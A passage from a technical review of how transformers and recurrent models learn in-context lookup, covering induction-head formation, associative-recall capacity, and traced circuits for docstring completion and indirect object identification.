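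To find the corresponding parts of the induction circuit, the researchers used a method they call clamping. From the first training step, they replaced some of the model's internal activations with the ones a finished component would produce, and let the rest learn normally. They used a version with one active head in layer 2 and observed how the loss curve changed:

| Part supplied from the start | What happened to the learning curve |
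|---|---|
| Nothing | Jump lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Jump with a similar shape |
| All of the previous-token step | Jump lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Jump lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | Mostly smooth |
| Everything except copying | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts interact: marking each token with its predecessor, matching the query to those marks, and copying the result to the output. Earlier work had focused on marking and matching and tended to treat copying as easy.

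Clamping also showed that adding characters delayed the jump because matching took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected. Adding tags slowed the learning of copying but not matching. In a lookup task, more attribute names should therefore make matching slower to learn, and more possible values should do the same for copying. These experiments enlarged only the vocabulary and kept two pairs in every prompt, so they don't show what happens with longer records.

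The previous-token step may have a jump of its own. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, developed a theory of how one attention head learns to copy the preceding token. It is a Bayesian theory, which here means that it works out the most probable attention pattern given the training data and a prior preference for small weights. They reduce the pattern to a mixture, with a share $m$ of the attention going specifically to the previous token and the rest spread evenly over all $L$ tokens. Getting that mixture from a softmax requires a score gap of

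$$b = \ln\frac{1+(L-1)m}{1-m}.$$

The preference for small weights adds a penalty that grows with $b^2$. At $L=25$, a gap of 1 gives $m=0.06$, a gap of 3 gives 0.43 and a gap of 5 gives 0.86. The first step away from even attention therefore increases the penalty but barely raises $m$, while a large gap raises $m$ much more. This creates two competing solutions, even attention and copying, with a barrier between them. More training data favours copying, which becomes the better solution at a critical amount of data.

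Trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. In the main example, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the copying pattern emerged gradually instead. For softmax attention, the data required grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$, where $L$ is the sequence length, so by this formula sequences of 250 tokens need about 29 times as much data as sequences of 25.

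Lavie and colleagues argue that such a switch gives no advance warning. Their argument applies to a setting in which they vary the amount of data and train the head directly to output the previous token. In a lookup model, a previous-token head isn't trained directly to do this, and it is only useful once a later head uses its output. Such a switch also can't fully explain the jump in Singh and colleagues' model, where a jump remained after they supplied the entire previous-token step. There can also be earlier signs during training. At epoch 23 of the pilot run in *Retrieval Motif Emergence*, one head already had a copying score of 0.77 while accuracy was still close to chance.

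In the six main runs, these signs were only loosely related to accuracy. The models passed 90% accuracy on held-out prompts between epochs 12 and 37. The score for attending to the right place crossed its threshold between epochs 17 and 131 in five runs and never did in the sixth. The copying score crossed its threshold between epochs 1 and 93. In one model, accuracy passed 90% at epoch 12, but the copying score didn't reach its threshold until epoch 93, and the attention score until epoch 122. A model can evidently use a rough version of the circuit long before these scores reach their thresholds.

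### More heads find the pattern sooner

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention is what holds learning back. They used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers, which an induction circuit can do. With some starting seeds, the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different times.

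For each task, the researchers took a saved copy of the model from just after it began to succeed and the saved copy immediately before that. They inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy into the earlier one, which recovered most of the difference in performance. The earlier model already had most of what the task required, but its heads were attending to the wrong places. In the number task, the important heads included a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied.

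The researchers then trained small models from scratch on tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one task, the input is a row of 16 random bits, and each output bit indicates whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The three positions differ for each output bit but stay the same throughout training. This sparse pattern, in which only a few positions matter, was hard to learn. The loss stayed flat and then fell in steps as the model learned to predict one output bit after another. Adding a bonus to the correct attention scores almost completely removed the delay.

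More heads helped, even when the total width stayed at 128 and each head became narrower. On the bit task, 128 heads with a width of one learned quickly. Heads this narrow learned more slowly on a second task, which also required them to carry information about which of several rules was in force. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each additional head gives training another independent chance to find a useful pattern. Adler's argument for many heads, in the last section, was about how many links they can store rather than how soon training finds them.

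Singh and colleagues' models learned faster with eight heads in layer 2 than with one, which is consistent with the idea. But the synthetic tasks used fixed positions, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that content-dependent patterns, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently. Looking up a position in the bit task is more like reading from a slot table than matching a label.

### Memorising or looking up

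If its training data repeats, a lookup model can store the answers in its weights instead of using label matching or slots. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) looked for the point at which a model stops memorizing and learns to copy.

Each training sequence was 64 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 64. It contained a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice, surrounded by random tokens, and the model had to predict the second copy. When every sequence had a new segment, a two-layer model with one head per layer at first learned only which tokens were common. After about 2,000 steps it learned to copy, and it could then also copy segments of 25 tokens drawn from a different distribution. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common.

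The copying circuit was close to the hand-built one. The layer 1 head attended to the previous token even in random text, and the layer 2 head matched tokens. Song and colleagues also found that the directions layer 1 writes to suddenly lined up with those layer 2 reads from when the model began to generalise.

The researchers then drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. The model learned to copy with a pool of 1,000 segments, and more slowly with 750. With fewer than 740, it failed to learn to copy within 20,000 steps. Models trained on small pools could still do well on segments they had seen in training, presumably because the first few tokens were enough to identify the rest. Their attention patterns looked very different from those of the models that copied.

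The figure of 740 is specific to this model, task and training time. As the pool shrank, learning slowed before it failed, so a longer run might well move the threshold. More generally, a model can see the same kind of prompt thousands of times without learning lookup if there are few enough different things to look up.

Musat and colleagues explain part of this competition mathematically. Their two-layer model sees pairs of tokens and must complete a repeated pair. Some tokens are common and usually have the same partner in every text, as "Alan" might usually precede "Turing". Others are so rare that only the prompt reveals their partner. Almost all the learning turned out to take place along four directions in the space of weights. Three of them build the label-matching circuit, and the fourth predicts the memorised partner directly. Training only these four numbers gave nearly the same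 learning curves as training the whole network. Memorisation needs just one of them, so it came first. Once in place, it removed most of the reason to learn the rest. If rare tokens make up a fraction $f_r$ of the queries, and common tokens have an unusual partner a fraction $f_v$ of the time, the gradient that builds the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v.$$

When both fractions are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the circuit can still form but gets only about a fifth of the push it would get without memorisation. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a prompt multiplies the push by about $b$, provided the prompt contains many more unrelated pairs.

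The theory simplifies the network considerably, for example by fixing the matrices that carry information between layers. But its prediction agrees with Bietti and colleagues' results for models trained only on typical partners. For the Mara prompt, the prediction suggests that training records should often contain implausible or previously unseen values.

### Positions used as addresses

Label matching and positional retrieval can also work together in one circuit. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) reports such a circuit in a model that applies rules defined in its prompt. The model's encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, and its decoder writes the answer. Each has two layers with eight heads per layer.

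A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and then show that the function S turns "B S D" into "pink blue pink". S gives the color of the symbol after it, then the color of the symbol before it, then the color of the symbol after it again. The model should therefore answer "blue red blue" when given "A S B". It answered 94% of new problems correctly.

The circuit first traces each colour in the example to its original position. Some heads match "pink" with D and record that D was in third place. Meanwhile, other heads match the colours with the symbols in the question and record, for example, that "blue" belongs to B, which is in third place there. The first word of the answer should be the colour of the symbol now in third place, so the decoder finds the colour marked "third", which is "blue", and copies it.

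So the model pairs colours with symbols by content but uses positions to carry the rule from the example to the question. Because it stores the position separately from the word, "third" can refer to D in the example and B in the question. Tang and colleagues also tried to identify the function from the model's internal vectors but did no better than chance. This is consistent with a circuit that follows the example without storing a description of S.

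When the position information of the two symbols in the question was swapped, the main output head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one, as the account predicted. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. A random shuffle of the position information did not produce the same systematic change. The swap only partly affected the answers because other heads do similar work. A second model with three layers in each half and four heads per layer had a similar circuit.

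The circuit was also brittle. In training, the function symbol always came second, as in "A S B". When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead, accuracy fell to chance. The model had learned to handle any combination of symbols and colours, which varied in training, but not the function symbol in a new position.

### How far the task decides the mechanism

Most of these experiments are designed so that easier alternatives to content matching fail. *Retrieval Motif Emergence* shuffles the pairs, and Singh and colleagues change the tags in every sequence. Their results show that models can learn to match content, but give little evidence that models would do so if an easier method also worked. A fairer test would allow both content lookup and positional retrieval during training, then evaluate the models on inputs where the two methods give different answers.

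*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Bietti and colleagues' trigger task. Each sequence consists of $\ell$ random tokens, a trigger and its partner, another $\ell$ random tokens, and the trigger again. The model must output the partner. Since the two gaps are equal, the partner is always in the middle of the sequence, so the model can reach perfect training accuracy either by copying the middle token or by finding the earlier trigger and copying the token after it. Testing with unequal gaps shows which method the model learned.

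The researchers analysed a one-layer model whose embeddings already include the previous token, so it does not have to learn that step. After one large gradient step, its attention weights contain a mixture of both solutions. The link from the trigger to its own mark gets stronger with every sequence, whatever the gap. The positional links are different for every gap, so each gets only part of the training signal. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of gap $\ell$, the strength of the strongest positional link relative to the content link is roughly

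$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 when all gaps have the same length, and 0.27 when gaps from 3 to 8 are equally likely. Kawata and colleagues trained models in both settings, using two triggers. When every gap was 3, the strongest link went from position 9 to position 5, exactly as expected from a slot table. When the gaps were mixed, the content link dominated.

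More triggers favour the positional solution, because all of them can share the same positional links, while each needs its own content link and occurs in fewer of the sequences. For the model to learn the content solution with $N$ triggers, $R$ therefore has to fall below a threshold proportional to $1/N$. Suppose the threshold is exactly $1/N$, there are ten triggers, and all gap lengths are equally likely. The training data then needs more than 12,000 different gap lengths if the gaps start at 1, but only 17 if they start at 10. Long gaps help because their signals are more similar in strength, so no single positional link stands out.

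This result suggests that adding attribute names to a lookup task with a fixed layout could make a model more likely to rely on position, even though the names carry all the information it needs. The result comes from a very simplified model, with absolute positions and a single update to each weight matrix. Three-layer models with ordinary training also shifted from position to content as the gaps became more varied, though less sharply. Those models had only one trigger, so the experiments did not test the effect of adding more.

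Variety in the data seems to matter even in networks without attention. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares transformers with a plain MLP. The MLP also learned a mechanism that the study classes as symbolic, meaning that it applies a rule regardless of the tokens. An intervention meant to detect such a mechanism changed the answer every time in all five runs. As the training data became more biased, the intervention worked less often in both kinds of network. The transformer's main advantage was that it learned faster, reaching its maximum accuracy after about 20,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the MLP.

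The task also determines how much of a circuit a model needs to learn. Adhikari's name-picking model needed only one layer. But a network may be unable to learn content lookup even when the task rewards it. In one-layer experiments, Urrutia and colleagues restricted rotary encoding to particular speeds. Models with only fast rotations did badly at finding a token by its content because the rotation disturbed the match, and models with only slow rotations did badly at finding a token by its index.

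Even a network with the right parts may need help from the training targets, as Muşat's models did on chains of lookups.

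## What happens to accuracy as attributes are added

Attributes can be added in three ways. The prompt can contain more label-value pairs, the vocabulary can contain more possible labels, or a single answer can depend on more values. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer handles more pairs and thousands of possible labels well. There is a clear reason to add heads only when an answer must combine several values.

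### More pairs in the prompt

Most experiments on this question use multi-query associative recall (MQAR), a task from *Zoology* by Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023). An MQAR prompt lists some pairs and then asks for several of the values, roughly like this:

> name Mara city Oslo job baker job ? name ? city ?

To build a sequence, the researchers split a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into labels and values, pair them at random and put some of the pairs at the start. Each of these labels appears once more later in the sequence, and the model has to output its value there. Short gaps between the two occurrences are more common than long ones, as in real text.

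The researchers trained two-layer models with widths from 64 to 512 on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. The attention model, with one head per layer, solved the task at every length with the smallest width. Models built on gated convolutions, an alternative to attention that uses less compute, exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least equal to the sequence length.

Attention doesn't need more width because it keeps a separate key and value vector for every earlier token, so its storage grows with the prompt. The width only has to be enough to tell labels apart. Attention does have to become sharper, but going from 64 to 512 tokens raises the required score by only about 2, by the softmax formula in the section on proofs. A convolution weights earlier tokens by their distance and uses the same weights for every prompt, but the distance from a query to its value varies. Recurrent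 models must compress all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size.

This experiment lengthened the sequences but kept the number of pairs constant. In another, the researchers fixed the length at 256 tokens and increased the number of pairs from 8 to 64. RetNet, a recurrent model, needed more width than full attention as the number of pairs grew. Attention restricted to a 32-token window did well up to 16 pairs, which take up 32 tokens, and then got worse.

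Depth matters more than width for attention. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found that one-layer attention models did no better than guessing at any width they tried, up to 2,048, with 64 pairs in 256 tokens. This is another case of training failing well before the communication bound makes failure unavoidable. Adding a simple convolution to the single layer solved the task, presumably because it gives each value access to its label.

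In all these experiments, the models were trained on prompts as long as those in the test, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model trained on short records can handle long ones. The three-to-four-pair test in the last section examined that question on a tiny scale. *Zoology* includes one test of two 7-billion-parameter models without any task-specific training. As the number of pairs rose from 16 to 256, RWKV, which has no attention, made steadily worse predictions, while Llama 2, a transformer, predicted about as well throughout.

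### How much a fixed memory can hold

Okpekpe and Orvieto later showed that part of the gap between attention and other architectures came from the choice of learning rate. Attention worked across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba, a recurrent model, scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly within a narrow range, which the coarse search in *Zoology* could easily miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width.

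Fixed memory still imposes a limit, which Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured. Linear attention drops the softmax, so a head can add all its keys and values into one matrix:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad \mathrm{out}_t = M_t^\top q_t.$$

This matrix is an associative memory like those in Bietti and colleagues' construction, except that its pairs come from the prompt rather than from training. The pairs interfere with each other more as their number grows.

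With a vocabulary of 8,192, models whose memory had $S$ entries recalled about $S/32$ pairs: 8 pairs for 256 entries, 32 for 1,024 and 128 for 4,096. Accuracy declined smoothly beyond that point. Changing the number of heads or parameters while keeping $S$ fixed made little difference. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) also reports that doubling the memory roughly doubled the number of pairs a model could handle, in tests with 32 to 4,096 pairs. Softmax attention solved every setting in Lindqvist and Orvieto's comparison.

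The limit is high at the size of a real language model. Given 4,096 pairs in a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, a single layer of linear attention recalled 3,018 of them. DeltaNet, a variant that corrects the stored value for a key instead of just adding to it, recalled 3,442.

A model can also fail long before its memory is full. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a preliminary study of very small models, found that recurrent models able to recall 32 pairs fell to chance when they had to recall 4 pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. A two-layer attention model solved this task. Training that started with short gaps and gradually lengthened them raised an unchanged recurrent model's accuracy from 2% to 100%. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 for training without this schedule. Extra text around a record can therefore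 cause a different problem from extra attributes in the record.

### Looking up a number in a phone book

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) tested lookup in models already trained on ordinary text. The prompt contained a phone book of random names and numbers, with entries such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", then two worked examples and a question about one of the names. The researchers compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar sizes, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When the phone book had at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia model was more accurate than the largest Mamba model. Yet at a given size, Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

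Their theoretical explanation starts from copying a whole string. They construct a two-layer transformer that runs the label-matching circuit with the previous $n$ tokens as the label. If there are $D$ possible tokens, the width needs to grow only with $n\log D$, and the circuit works for strings of up to $D^n$ tokens unless some sequence of $n$ tokens repeats. In a random string of length $L$, the probability of a repeat is below

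$$\frac{L^2}{D^n}.$$

For 300 random letters and $n=5$, that is less than 0.8%.

A trained transformer seemed to work much the same way. Its copying accuracy held up when the researchers inserted repeated sequences of up to four tokens, but started to fall at five.

A model with $b$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^b$ different states after reading a string, so it can reproduce at most $2^b$ of the $D^L$ possible strings. To copy them all, it needs at least $L\log_2 D$ bits.

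This bound doesn't explain why Mamba fell behind at 70 entries. Seventy random ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, plus whatever the names require, while a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the large Mamba models in their copying tests probably had enough room for the text.

A better clue comes from a lookup task that put the query either before or after a random string. The query was a short sequence, which the models had to find in the string and then output what followed it. They trained on strings of up to 30 tokens. When the query came after the string, transformers lost only a little accuracy at lengths up to 100, but recurrent models did poorly beyond their training lengths. When the query came first, the recurrent models handled longer strings perfectly, since they could ignore everything that didn't match. Recurrent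 models seem to have trouble storing many pairs before the query identifies the one they need.

Ordinary training may give models too little practice at copying from context. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of the tokens in a sample of web text completed a rare pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A softmax model learned to copy from such text, but a comparable linear model did not copy reliably until they trained it specifically on copying. The linear models' disadvantage was largest when a rare word reappeared after the same preceding word at least 512 tokens later, which is where an induction head should help most.

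### Different mechanisms behind similar accuracy

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that do well at lookup work the same way. They trained two-layer models on prompts with 32 pairs and a single query, again with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They then replaced the requested label in the prompt with another, which made the answer wrong, and restored one internal vector between the two layers.

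Suppose the damaged label is "city". If restoring the vector at "Oslo" repairs the answer, the first layer has already copied "city" there, as in the label-matching circuit. If restoring the vector at the query repairs it, the first layer has already done the whole lookup. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for models of width 256:

| Model | Intact prompt | Label damaged | Restored at label | Restored at value | Restored at query |
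|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 8% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

Attention and Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention, mark the value with its label, while Mamba and DeltaNet finish the lookup in one layer. The models' accuracies are fairly close, so accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

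Mamba also links labels to values before it retrieves anything, which makes the contrast less stark, but it does so inside a single layer and at an unexpected position. Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution that mixes up to four neighbouring tokens. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some extent, this convolution carried the label past its value to the next label. In "city Oslo job", the position of "job" would then hold information about "city".

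Researchers disagree about whether Mamba needs the convolution. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that it failed without the convolution, whereas Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a well-tuned Mamba could succeed without it. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, tuning allowed a relative of DeltaNet to work without its convolution, but not their version of Mamba-2.

The attention model's accuracy fell from 100% to 6% when the researchers removed its position embeddings. This makes sense for a circuit that has to attend to the previous token.

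The researchers also tested a task in which the distance between label and value varied, so a head that always attends one position back would not be enough. They generated strings from a grammar and asked the model to name the symbol that governed another. Attention still stored the link at the value. But when they excluded some combinations of query and answer from training, a model scored 96% on familiar combinations and only 68% on new ones. Some combinations are more common than others under the grammar, so the model had probably memorised part of the task.

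### More possible labels

A model with a large vocabulary has to distinguish many labels even if each prompt contains only a few. In the experiment with 32 pairs, an attention model of width 16 gave the right answer a probability of 2%, while a model of width 32 gave it 100%. One-hot vectors would have required thousands of dimensions.

This agrees with the theory of exact matching, in which the required width grows only logarithmically with the number of labels. The agreement is loose because the experiment used only one vocabulary size, so it shows that a small width can be enough but not how the required width grows. Singh and colleagues found that more labels can also make matching slower to learn.

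In a direct measurement on linear attention, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that capacity fell from about $S/32$ to $S/36$ pairs when they increased the vocabulary from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. This is close to the $S/37$ expected if capacity is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this high capacity. A memory matrix with keys of length $d_k$ can store only about $d_k$ values if the model has to reconstruct each one faithfully, but nearly $d_k^2$, reduced by a logarithmic factor, if it only has to pick the right value from a known vocabulary. Looking up "Oslo" is the easier task, because the output only has to be closer to "Oslo" than to any other word.

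The number of trained parameters is separate from this memory. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that recurrent models with feed-forward layers can do associative recall with a parameter count that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

### More values at once

Each query in MQAR has its own position, where the model outputs one value, so the model does not need to combine several values. The same head can therefore answer all the queries in parallel with a single matching rule, which is why one head per layer was enough for dozens of pairs and thousands of labels.

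The situation changes if one output depends on several values. A one-layer toy model with two heads illustrates this. Its prompts contain two important tokens, each a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and end in 0. The right answer depends on which two occur, in either order. Each head learns an order of preference and attends almost entirely to the first token on its list that is present:

| Head | Order of preference |
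|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 |

Suppose the prompt contains 3 and 4. Head A attends to 3, which implies there is no 2, so it raises the answers for the pairs 3–3, 3–4 and 3–1. Head B attends to 4, which implies there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4–4, 4–3 and 4–2. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads. Because the lists run in opposite directions, the two heads together always attend to both tokens. Each head's output also depends on tokens it is not attending to.

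This is an example of attention head superposition, in which a model spreads a computation over several heads instead of giving each head a separate function. Two heads handle four possible tokens and ten possible answers. But two heads are also an obvious choice for combining two tokens, so one could equally describe the arrangement as a division of labour. The task doesn't require two heads, because a single head with at least four dimensions can solve it by keeping the four tokens separate in its output.

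The toy model is consistent with Yu and colleagues' result that the useful number of heads depends on how many values an answer combines. The single-head solution doesn't contradict their theorem, because the penalty for having too few heads becomes large only on long inputs.

Extra heads can also serve as backups. *Attention as Conditioning* compares two ways of using $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, when each head fails with probability at most $p$. If every head in a layer stores the same association, the overall error is at most about $Lp^H$. If each head carries different information that the model needs, the error is at most about $LHp$. For one layer with four heads and $p = 1\%$, these bounds are one in 100 million and 4%. The first bound assumes the heads fail independently, but heads trained together may not.

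In larger models, each head appears to do several jobs, and each job appears to be shared among several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, preliminary notes from the AI company Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 learned features to approximate attention in an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could move information using any mixture of the attention patterns in a layer. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The features involved in induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often used nearly the same mixture. A similar analysis of two layers with clear induction heads worked better when it treated the layers together, which suggests that some of these features also extend across layers.

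These features describe what information moves and where it goes, but not why a head attends to one token rather than another. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain this by breaking attention scores down into matching features of queries and keys. In almost every version they tried, almost everything the method captured came from about 1,000 induction features, including some that matched surnames or words for directions rather than exact tokens. But the method did not closely reproduce the original attention patterns with a reasonably small number of active features, so the real matching rules may be more complicated.

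## How small language models copy names in sentences and code

A model trained on ordinary text and code gets no separate training on lookup. Nobody chooses the labels or shuffles the records in its training data, and any copying circuit it develops shares the network with everything else the model does. Researchers have traced two such circuits in detail. One fills in argument names in the documentation of a Python function, and the other identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something.

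### Completing a docstring

A docstring is a block of text under the first line of a Python function that describes the function. One common style gives each argument its own line, in the same order as in the definition:

```
def load(self, path, size, mode, owner):
    """fetch page record

    :param path: river stone
    :param size: paper lamp
    :param
```

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a model with four attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs predicts the next word when it should be an argument name, such as "mode". Neel Nanda had trained the model on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code. When the argument names were chosen at random, the model predicted the right one about 75% of the time.

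At least three methods lead to "mode":

- Matching: find "size", the last documented argument, in the definition and take the argument after it.
- Counting: this is the third line, so take the third argument.
- Exclusion: skip the arguments that already have a line and take the earliest one left.

Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model does some matching (content lookup) and some counting (positional retrieval), although either alone would be enough. Counting seemed to be less robust.

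To isolate matching, they added arguments at the front of the definition, as in `def load(self, color, depth, path, size, mode, owner)`, and left the docstring unchanged. The third argument is now "path" and the earliest undocumented one is "color", so only matching yields "mode". The model was still right 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The drop from 75% doesn't measure how much the model had relied on the other methods, because a docstring that skips arguments is also unusual and makes the answer less obvious.

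The circuit for matching works as follows:

| Layer | Position | What the head does there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "size" in the docstring | Marks it with the "param" before it |
| 2 | Final "param" | Brings in "size" from the docstring |
| 2 | Comma after "size" in the definition | Copies "size" onto the comma |
| 3 | "mode" in the definition | Copies "size" from the comma onto "mode" |
| 4 | Final "param" | Two mover heads find the argument marked "size" and copy it |

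The hand-built circuit skipped the comma, a separator, with a single head. This model skips it in two steps, using heads that attend loosely to the last few tokens rather than exactly to the previous one.

Heimersheim and Janiak traced the circuit with activation patching between prompts that differed in some of the argument names. Changing "size" had a large effect and changing "path" had almost none, so the model matches mainly on the last argument rather than the whole list. The mover heads attended to all the arguments in the definition, but only about twice as much to the right one, and the right answer's logit was on average only 0.5 above that of the strongest wrong argument.

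The evidence for the first row of the table is weaker. Every prompt had "param" in the same places, so patching between prompts could not reveal a head that carries only "param". The researchers looked for such a head separately, by replacing one "param" and inspecting attention patterns, and they were less confident about the result.

### One head with two jobs

The two rows for layer 2 describe the same head. At "param" it acts as an induction head and attends to the word that followed an earlier "param". At a comma it attends to the last few tokens. At most ordinary words it attends to the start of the text and does very little. A label such as "induction head" can therefore describe what a head does at only some tokens.

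The prompt also repeats the label "Param", which comes before both "path" and "size". Plain matching would divide the attention between the two words, but the induction head attends much more to "size". Swapping their position embeddings barely changed its attention, so the preference does not come from those embeddings. It seems to come from a head in layer 1 that attends mostly to the start of the text, but slightly less at each later token because its attention is spread over more tokens. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped this head's attention patterns at "path" and "size", the induction head's preference reversed. The trained model counts tokens in the same way as Wang and Sato's construction for transformers without positional encoding, even though it has position embeddings.

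Heimersheim and Janiak tested whether the heads they had found were enough by replacing the outputs of all the others with outputs from a changed prompt. With eight of the 32 heads intact, the model reached 42% accuracy, compared with 56% for the full model. Keeping a ninth raised this to 48%, and two more raised it to 58%. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads were making the right answer less likely. They say that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. Measured by accuracy, it recovers slightly more, 25 of the 39 percentage points between chance (17%) and the full model.

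### Who receives the ticket?

The second circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the station, John gave a ticket to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

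No label in the sentence points to "Mary". The model has to find her by elimination, and a simple procedure would be to collect the names, drop any that occur twice and output the one that remains. The researchers found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Copy "John" onto it |
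| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and record the same thing |
| Inhibition | 4 | Last word | Read this record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |
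| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the model's output. This version of activation patching changes what one head sends directly to a chosen later component, while every other head keeps its original output. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name appears twice.

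The name movers' role is the best established. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. The researchers also simulated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five words the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries (Q-composition). When the researchers patched this route, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

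### Avoiding a name or avoiding a place

An inhibition head could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. If the opening names trade places ("When John and Mary went…"), the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is somewhere else. If two new names fill the same places, the position signal stays intact and the name signal becomes irrelevant. The table shows the model's preference for the right name after each patch, measured as a difference in logits:

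| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing the name signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". A sum of the two effects fits the table well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

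where each $s$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. So position counts for a little over twice as much as the name itself.

The position signal seems to be relative. Adding words at the start of the sentence moved both occurrences of "John" without changing the distance between them, and the patched outputs then worked as well as before (3.57 instead of 3.56). The signal appears to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the inhibition heads, while patching from sentences with a different name in the same place caused less than 8%.

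As in the hand-built pointer circuit, the position comes from matching content, here the two mentions of "John", so this is not positional retrieval. But this pointer marks a position to avoid instead of one to read.

Wang and colleagues also used their understanding of the circuit to design inputs that mislead the model. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", both names occurred twice, and the model chose the wrong one in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. The extra words alone did not cause the errors, since the error rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The model was still right more than three quarters of the time with both names repeated, so it must have some other way of telling the two people apart.

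### What the induction heads do here

The plain induction circuit would get both tasks wrong. At the final "param" it would predict "path" or "size", the words that followed "param" earlier. After "gave a ticket to" it would match the earlier "to" in "went to the station" and predict "the".

Both trained circuits contain induction heads, but other heads use their output. In the docstring model, the induction head's result becomes the query for a second lookup, so the whole circuit resembles two label-matching circuits in a row. The earlier theory predicts this structure for a lookup that depends on another lookup, which explains why two layers would not be enough. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads match "John" with "John" as usual, but the later heads use only the location of the match. They don't use the word after the first "John", which a plain induction head would copy to the output.

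In both circuits, separate heads near the end of the network do the last step, copying the token they attend to. Finding the token and copying it are therefore easier to tell apart than in the plain circuit, where one head does both.

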